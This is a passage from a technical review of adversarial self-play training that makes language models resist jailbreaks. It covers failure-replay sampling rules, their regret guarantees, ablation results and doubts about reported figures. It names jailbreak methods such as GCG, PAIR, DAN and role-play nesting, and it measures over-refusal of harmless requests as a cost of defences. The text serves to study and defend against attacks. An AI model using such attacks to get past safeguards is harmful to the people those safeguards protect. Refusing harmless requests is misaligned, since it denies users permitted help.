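| GRPO, common sense | GLM4-9B | 77.9% | 84.9% | 82.6% |

DUCB-OGD beat uniform sampling in every row, but in the fourth row a fixed mixture beat DUCB-OGD by almost three points. That mixture took its weights from a short preliminary run and never adapted them, so tracking the worst source doesn't always work better than fixed weights. Only the third row has results from repeated runs. Over three runs, the average gain over uniform sampling was 2.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

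The method also added little time per step, taking 21.94 seconds compared with 21.90 for uniform sampling. But the results support the general approach more than the theorem, because the tested version differed from the one the theorem covers. It used AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, mixed several sources in each batch, smoothed the losses differently and forced some exploration early on.

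### Testing old data again

An earlier method from the same group is closer to replay. Zang, Turkcan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Collection for Robust Learning Across Multiple Distributions*, describe UCB-OGD, which keeps every example it has collected. At each step, it measures the current model's loss on all of them and picks the source with the highest

average current loss + C × √(α ln t / (2n))

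where n is the number of stored examples from that source. It then collects a few new examples from the source and trains on a random batch of its old and new ones.

Because UCB-OGD retests all its stored examples, a source's score stays current even when the sampler hasn't picked it for a long time. The guarantee improves to order √(K × T × ln T), and the learning rate can return to its usual 1/√T. With 80 sources, 10,000 steps and eight new examples per step, the main sampler term is about 1,900, including constants, well below the largest possible loss of 10,000.

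This guarantee doesn't account for overfitting to replayed examples. A model that trains repeatedly on stored examples may do better on them than on new examples from the same source, which would make its measured loss too low. In a failure pool, for example, a defender might learn to refuse 80 particular prompts but still comply when an attacker rewords them. The 2025 paper adds a third part to the regret, called generalisation regret, to account for the difference between stored and new examples. It takes the size of this part from general results on overfitting and doesn't prove a limit for the models it trains.

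A failure pool also has a bias in the other direction, because it stores only the prompts that worked, whereas UCB-OGD stores every example. If 5% of role-play attacks succeed, a pool of only those successes would make role play look far more dangerous than it is.

In a test with three traffic cameras and a budget of 2,500 labelled images, UCB-OGD achieved a detection score of 61.7 on the worst camera, compared with 57.0 for random selection. It reached 57.0 with 2,160 images. On a ten-class image set, its accuracy on the worst class was 52.3%, compared with 36.3% for random selection and 53.0% for the best existing method of choosing images to label.

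Retesting the whole store takes longer as it grows. For language models, Zang and colleagues estimate in a later paper that each stored item adds 0.36 seconds per step. On that estimate, a pool of 80 would add about 29 seconds to a 21-second step. A developer could save time by testing the pool only every ten steps. With a complete set of current scores, a bandit rule would hardly be necessary, because the sampler would no longer have to estimate the hardness of cases it hadn't replayed.

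### Checking the assumptions against Safety Self-Play

The table compares the main assumptions behind DUCB-OGD with what Safety Self-Play does.

| Assumption | Safety Self-Play |
|---|---|
| A source's average loss is a convex function of the weights | False for neural networks |
| The list of sources is fixed | The goals are fixed, but the cases in the pools change |
| Each draw from a source is new and independent | Replays repeat stored prompts, and past failures decide what the system stores |
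| Each update is a step of plain gradient descent | AdamW rescales the steps |
| The sampler combines several recent results | It keeps only the latest result |
| Every update tries to reduce the loss that the sampler tracks | Replayed goals train the attacker, which can make the defender's task harder |
| Each new result comes from the current model | True for the case that the system has just replayed |

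Convexity matters most for the benchmark. Gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum of a convex loss, so training can approach θ*. Without convexity, the 2025 paper by Zang and colleagues guarantees only that a smoothed version of the method approaches a "Pareto stationary" point. At such a point, some weighted average of the sources' gradients is zero, so no small step improves every source to first order. A defender could stop there while still answering most requests written in cipher, if the update that would fix this also made it worse at resisting role play.

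None of the regret theorems therefore applies to Safety Self-Play as Wang and colleagues describe it, but some of the reasoning behind them carries over. A lower learning rate keeps stored scores accurate for longer, the latest result is a good guide when there is little noise, and retesting a case removes the error from staleness.

A developer could also redesign the system to satisfy more of the assumptions. DUCB-OGD could choose among eight frozen attackers, each with its own style, that write new prompts throughout training. The sources would then be fixed and the draws independent. The convexity assumption would still fail. The developer would also have given up replay, because the theorem requires new prompts. UCB-OGD allows stored prompts, but its guarantee then depends on how well the defender generalises from them.

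### Rare catastrophic failures

Even if a regret guarantee held exactly, the sampler could neglect prompts that cause the most serious failures. Suppose a stored prompt produces instructions for a mass-casualty weapon once in every 1,000 answers. Its hardness is about 0.001, so ignoring it for 10,000 turns adds at most 10 to the regret. Counting each of these answers as a million times worse than an ordinary failure would give the prompt more weight, but regret limits grow with the range of rewards, so the Exp3 limit for 80 cases would rise from 4,900 to 4.9 billion.

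*Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea from AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, treats the problem as one of testing. The arms are whole "experts", each of which responds to every input. A developer could use saved versions of a defender as the experts. The program tests the experts where their mistakes do no harm, then picks one to deploy. Testing a saved version doesn't train it, so its rewards stay fixed and the difficulties with policy regret don't arise.

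Testing on ordinary inputs would take too long. If one request in a million triggers a catastrophe, a developer needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. The post instead draws inputs from a guess about where catastrophes occur, then corrects for how much more often the guess produces them. The guess can be poor, but it needs a "grain of truth", which means it must give each dangerous input at least 1/a of the probability that input has among real catastrophes, for some known number a. If a is 100, at least one test in 100 hits a dangerous input on average, and about 300 tests give the same 95% chance. The number of tests then depends on a instead of how rare catastrophes are.

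A failure pool is a guess of this kind, but it gives no probability to evicted prompts or to attacks that the attacker never learned to write. Occasionally retesting evicted prompts would help with the first gap, and adding attacks written by people or other models would help with the second.

The guess must also contain a grain of truth for every expert, which the post says may be very difficult to achieve. A pool built from one version's failures gives little information about inputs on which only another version fails. The method also assumes that at least one expert carries no risk of catastrophe. A defender that refuses everything would meet this condition, so the payoff would also have to reward helpfulness.

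## What experiments show about replaying failures

Safety Self-Play made four small language models much harder to jailbreak, but most of the improvement came without replay. Replaying failures lowered attack success a little further. Choosing those failures with the UCB rule instead of at random lowered average attack success for every model, by about two percentage points on three of them and 0.3 on the fourth.

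Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-3-8B on 5,000 harmful goals and ran each experiment three times. They tested the models on goals outside the training set, using six attack methods. GCG adds a string of characters chosen using the model's gradients. PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly. DAN and DeepInception hide the request in role play or nested fiction, and SAA combines a template with a search for a suffix that works.

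### No replay, random replay and UCB

The table gives the average ASR over the six attacks.

| Model | Original model | Self-play, no replay | Uniform replay | UCB replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 77.7% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Vicuna | 81.3% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama | 68.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral | 74.9% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

On Qwen, the full system lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 75.7 points, and self-play without replay accounts for 72.6 of them. But adding UCB replay cuts the remaining ASR by more than half.

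Uniform replay beat no replay in all 24 combinations of model and attack, and UCB beat uniform replay in 20. The exceptions were GCG on Vicuna and GCG, PAIR and TAP on Mistral, where uniform replay did better by 0.1 to 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that the full system has the lowest ASR for every attack. The four gaps are too small to show that UCB is worse there, but its advantage on Mistral comes entirely from DAN, DeepInception and SAA.

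The paper gives two conflicting results for SAA on Vicuna, and the table uses the higher one. With the lower one, UCB's lead over uniform replay would grow from 1.9 to 2.7 points.

Comparing uniform replay with UCB replay is fairer than comparing replay with no replay. Replayed cases are added to the fresh ones in each batch, so the version without replay trains on fewer cases. It also lacks both pools, so some of replay's benefit could come from the attack pool, which trains the attacker, rather than from the defender's practice on old jailbreaks.

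Even the comparison with uniform replay doesn't show that UCB works because it favors hard cases. With the published settings, UCB replays new failures first and otherwise mostly rotates through the pool, so each case comes back about every ten steps. Under uniform replay, a case has a 12% chance of waiting more than 20 steps. UCB's advantage could come from shorter waits or from returning quickly to new failures. A rule that ignored hardness and always chose the least-replayed case would help settle this, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

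### Doubts about the figures

The benefit of uniform replay over no replay is surprisingly consistent, at between 0.5 and 1.3 points in all 24 combinations, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the results for the two versions were independent, chance alone would produce that much variation even with about 20,000 attack attempts behind each figure. The two benchmarks that supplied the test goals contain about 920 goals in total, or 2,760 attempts over three runs, which would produce more variation. Testing both versions on the same goals reduces the expected variation, but probably not enough to explain such consistent results. Wang and colleagues report neither the size of their test set nor the spread between runs.

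The comparison with other defences has a different problem. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (Li and Song, 2025) describes a rival system, ACE-Safety, which Li and Song have since renamed MACE. Both papers report how an undefended Vicuna model and the same eight rival defences did against GCG, PAIR and TAP, and all 27 figures are identical. For Mistral, 21 of 27 are identical, although Li and Song used Mistral-7B and Wang and colleagues name Mistral-3-8B.

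The measures differ too. Li and Song average a rate based on the absence of refusal phrases with one based on a judge's verdict, whereas Wang and colleagues use only a judge. Wang and colleagues most likely copied the rival results. If so, their claim to beat those defences rests partly on figures from a different measure and a different model. Of the copied figures, the replay ablation depends only on the original models' rates.

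### Lost abilities and refused requests

Safety Self-Play also made the models worse at other tasks. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Mistral on six benchmarks of maths, coding and general knowledge, and all 18 scores fell. The average loss was 4.5 points for Qwen, 4.9 for Llama and 5.4 for Mistral. The largest single drop was on school maths problems, where Llama's score fell from 84.5% to 75.3%. These losses are smaller than those from some rival defences, but they don't fit the claim that the system maintains the models' usefulness.

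Such losses are avoidable. Yu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.3% on the same general-knowledge test before training with DACE, which also trains on harmless prompts, and 73.5% after.

The over-refusal rates of about 25% are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't say how often the original models refused the same prompts. Li and Song do report this baseline for ACE-Safety: their Llama model refused 61.8% of harmless requests in a difficult test before training and 63.9% afterwards. Without the baseline, the defence would seem to have caused far more over-refusal than it did.

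Wang and colleagues don't report abilities or over-refusal for the versions without replay or with uniform replay, so it is unknown whether UCB's lower attack success rate comes with more refusals of harmless requests. Repeated training on the hardest prompts could have that effect, since none of the training goals is harmless.

### How both rewards can rise

With a failure pool, the average rewards of both roles rise during training, which only replayed cases make possible. Wang and colleagues take the rise as a sign that both roles are improving. Suppose that a share w of each role's scores comes from replays. Let A be the attacker's average reward on replayed goals and D the defender's average reward on replayed prompts. Then

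attacker's average + defender's average = 1 + w × (A + D − 1)

The total can exceed 1 only if A + D does, and replay alone would not raise A + D that high. Suppose the model never changes, and attacks work 20% of the time on half of the goals and 80% of the time on the rest. The attacker fails mostly on the harder goals, so they make up 80% of new entries to the attack pool. When these entries are first replayed, the attacker's success rate, A, is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The defender fails mostly on prompts from the easier goals, so its success rate on first replay, D, is also 0.32. If half of all scores come from replays, the total is only 0.82.

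If the share of replays stays constant, a rise in both the attacker's and the defender's scores is evidence of learning, because the model must be doing better on stored cases than an unchanged model would. But the defender might only have learned to refuse those particular prompts, and the attacker might only have found one working prompt for each goal. On fresh attacks the two scores always add up to 1, however skilled both roles become. Separate curves for fresh and replayed cases would show where the rise occurs. To find out whether the learning carries over to new attacks, a developer would have to test saved versions of the defender on a fixed set of attacks that it never trained on.

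### Keeping every attack or only those that still work

Alternating rounds of attack and defence predate Safety Self-Play. In *MART* (2023), an attacker writes new prompts for the current defender in each round, and the defender trains to resist them. The rate of unsafe answers fell by 84.7% when a reward model judged them, but by only 53.7% when people did. If the starting rate was the same under both measures, people found about three times as many remaining violations as the reward model.

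A system can avoid choosing among old attacks by training on all of them. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) do this in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*. They store successful and failed attacks separately, and the attacker uses the failed ones to generate new strategies. After each round, they retrain the original defender on the successful attacks and ordinary conversations. Restarting from the original model is meant to prevent forgetting, because the defender learns all its defences in the same round of training.

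In a test on 100 new goals, with eight attempts at each, the trained attacker succeeded on 73% of the goals against the original defender but only 4% against the retrained one. Further training of the attacker raised this to 9%, and the next defender lowered it to 7%, a difference of only two goals. The ablations vary the attacker's type, size and training data, so they don't show how much forgetting the restart prevents. Retraining also takes more compute as the store grows.

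After each round, ACE-Safety tries the previous round's attacks on the updated defender and keeps only those that still work. This retest decides which attacks stay, so the method has no bandit rule. The defender trains on the retained attacks, new attacks, and attacks that the latest attacker generated against the previous defender. As in Safety Self-Play, the current model writes new answers to each stored prompt.

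When Li and Song removed the surviving attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) against the defender rose by 5.0%. They probably mean percentage points, since a relative increase of 5% would raise the full system's 8.8% only to 9.2%. This is some of the most direct evidence that retaining surviving attacks helps. But removing them may also have left the defender with less training data, and Li and Song call for comparisons using equal compute. The ASR rose more when they froze the attacker (12.8%) or replaced its planned search with random rewriting (20.7%).

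Retesting once after each round still leaves the decision to a small sample. DACE instead keeps a running estimate for each successful attack. It counts later successes s and refusals f, and multiplies both counts by 0.9 at the start of every round so that old results fade. The estimated success rate is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

For each attack, DACE draws a random number from a probability distribution with this average, then replays the attacks with the highest numbers. This is Thompson sampling, an alternative to UCB. An attack with one success and one refusal has the same estimate, 0.5, as an attack with five of each. But draws for the less-tested attack have a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the other, so it gets a very high number more often. DACE's exploration therefore depends on how uncertain the estimate is, unlike the bonus in Safety Self-Play.

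DACE removes an attack when its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. A new attack starts with one success. If the defender refuses it in the next round, the counts are 0.9 successes and 1 refusal, the estimate is 0.49, and the attack stays. After a second refusal, the estimate is 0.38 and the attack leaves. Unlike in Safety Self-Play, a single lucky refusal is not enough to remove an attack. But a prompt that works 30% of the time will eventually leave this pool too, because its estimate will settle near 0.33 if the system replays it every round.

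Yu and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other. No defender had an ASR above 1.88% against attackers from earlier rounds. This is good evidence against widespread forgetting, and it doesn't depend on memorised prompts, because the old attackers can write new ones. It is weaker evidence of what the replay rule contributes, because DACE also rewards its attacker for covering many combinations of topic and style. DACE's lead over earlier systems in the main results reflects both the replay rule and this reward.

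### Using past attacks to find new ones

An attack's reward falls after the defender trains on it, which is a problem for a bandit that chooses replays. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fall to make an attacker explore. The attacker searches for prompts that draw harmful answers, and the defender periodically trains to refuse the successful ones. Similar prompts then earn little reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. After each defender update, the system resets the attacker and clears its memory, but keeps all the successful prompts in a separate store.

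At the end, a new attacker learns from the whole store and writes 1,024 prompts for the defender's final training. Yun and colleagues compared this adaptive setup with a fixed one, in which the same kind of attacker trained against a defender that never changed. Both setups allowed the same number of scored attempts. A defender trained on prompts from the fixed setup gave harmful answers to 31.28% of attacks from the adaptive one, while a defender trained on prompts from the adaptive setup gave harmful answers to 0.07% of attacks from the fixed one. Updating the defender added only about 6% to the training time.

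The experiment is well controlled, but it tests the defender's updates and the attacker's resets together, and it doesn't test replay. It also leaves doubts about whether the defender refuses too often. One example attack simply asks whether it is wrong to want to hurt people, which a model could answer safely. The defender kept its scores on six general benchmarks, but those don't measure how often it refuses harmless questions.

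*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) carries over knowledge about which kinds of attack work. It builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and gives every option a weight. After a success, it multiplies the weights of the options it used by up to 1.4, capping any one option at 0.15 so that none can dominate. It also raises the weights of the successful options' categories, so that related options are tried more often.

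ARES's adaptive search raised the share of safe answers from 88% with uniform sampling to 95% on one public benchmark, and from 91% to 97% on another. As with Red-Bandit, the gain came from choosing which new attacks to try. ARES doesn't repeatedly choose old prompts from a pool of failures.

ARES sorts its failures in a way that would be useful for a pool. It separates cases where the defender gives a harmful answer, cases where the reward model prefers one, and cases where both happen. Training a defender on the last group with the faulty reward model would reinforce the harmful answers, so ARES corrects the reward model first. In Safety Self-Play, a case from that group would never enter the defence pool, because the judge would have passed the answer.

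After the repair, attacks from a second ARES search succeeded 4.3% of the time, down from 63.5%. That search used the same kinds of building blocks as the first, so it doesn't show how the defender would handle other attacks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that ARES isn't designed to stop GCG.

### A fairer test of replay rules

Of these experiments, the one with the uniform version of Safety Self-Play comes closest to comparing replay rules with equal compute. Sood and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing old attacks, but for prompt injection. A better experiment would record the fresh attacks from one self-play run, then train several copies of the same defender on them, each with a different replay rule. Every copy would see the same fresh attacks, so differences between the finished defenders would come from replay and chance.

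One copy would choose replays with UCB, one would sample them uniformly, and one would replay the case that had waited longest. A fourth would use extra fresh attacks instead of replays. All four should generate the same number of answers, make the same number of judge calls and receive the same number of updates. If the UCB copy did no better than the copy that replayed the longest-waiting case, UCB's hardness term would be adding little. The developer should then repeat the comparison with live self-play, because a replay rule can also change what the attacker learns to write.

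Small differences in attack success rate (ASR) take many attempts to detect. On Qwen, the ASR was roughly 4% with uniform replay and 2% with UCB replay. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 1,140 attempts against each defender. The gap on Mistral requires about 80,000 per defender. More attempts don't remove differences between training runs, so each replay rule also needs several training runs.

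The test should include whole families of attack that the defender never trained on, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 did. Testing only new goals is not enough, because the defender may have trained on the same style of attack. In Lifelong Safety Alignment, the final defender stopped every attack in a test of six familiar types, but SAA, an attack held out of training, still succeeded 38% of the time, down from 96% after the first round of training.

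Attackers should also adapt to each finished defender, with the same budget for every defender. The average attack success rate against ACE-Safety's defender was 8.8% for standard attacks and 17.5% for the final attacker from its own training. DACE's version of Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.2% of plain harmful requests. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker that develops its own strategies, raised that rate to 42.8%. In multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten attack strategies succeeded for 79.1% of harmful requests.

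The attacker from training can be a poor substitute for a new one when testing a defender. Yu and colleagues tested the attacker from MAGIC, another system that trains both an attacker and a defender, on four outside models. It succeeded 43.9% of the time halfway through training but 14.3% at the end, lower than before training began. A low success rate for the final attacker against MAGIC's final defender would therefore be weak evidence that the defender is robust.

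Old cases need retests too, including those the system has evicted. Yu and colleagues define forgetting as the average rise in an attack's success rate since the round that produced it, which can miss a relapse. Suppose an attack produced at step 50 works 80% of the time at that step, 5% at step 100 and 40% at step 200. It doesn't count as forgotten because its success rate has fallen 40 points since step 50, even though the rate has risen 35 points since step 100. A better measure compares the latest rate with the rate at eviction. Testing a few rewordings of each prompt would also show whether the defender had learned more than the exact text.

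To catch over-refusal, the test should include harmless prompts that look like attacks, and the developer should also report how often the original model refuses them. The developer must not train on these prompts. Lifelong Safety Alignment trained on prompts from XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, so XSTest is no longer a fair test of that system. When Liang and colleagues left out the data meant to prevent over-refusal, safe answers on one benchmark rose from 97% to 99%, but wrongful refusals rose from 10% to 19%.

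A judge not used in training should score the answers, and people should check a sample. Liang and colleagues had 100 answers labeled by three researchers, who agreed with all of the judge's "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones.

A single experiment also needs to test all the replay rules against the same attacks and with the same judge, because results from different papers aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues report that GCG succeeds 85.2% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, while Yu and colleagues report 43.9% for the same attack on the same model. That gap is about 20 times the difference between uniform and UCB replay on Qwen.
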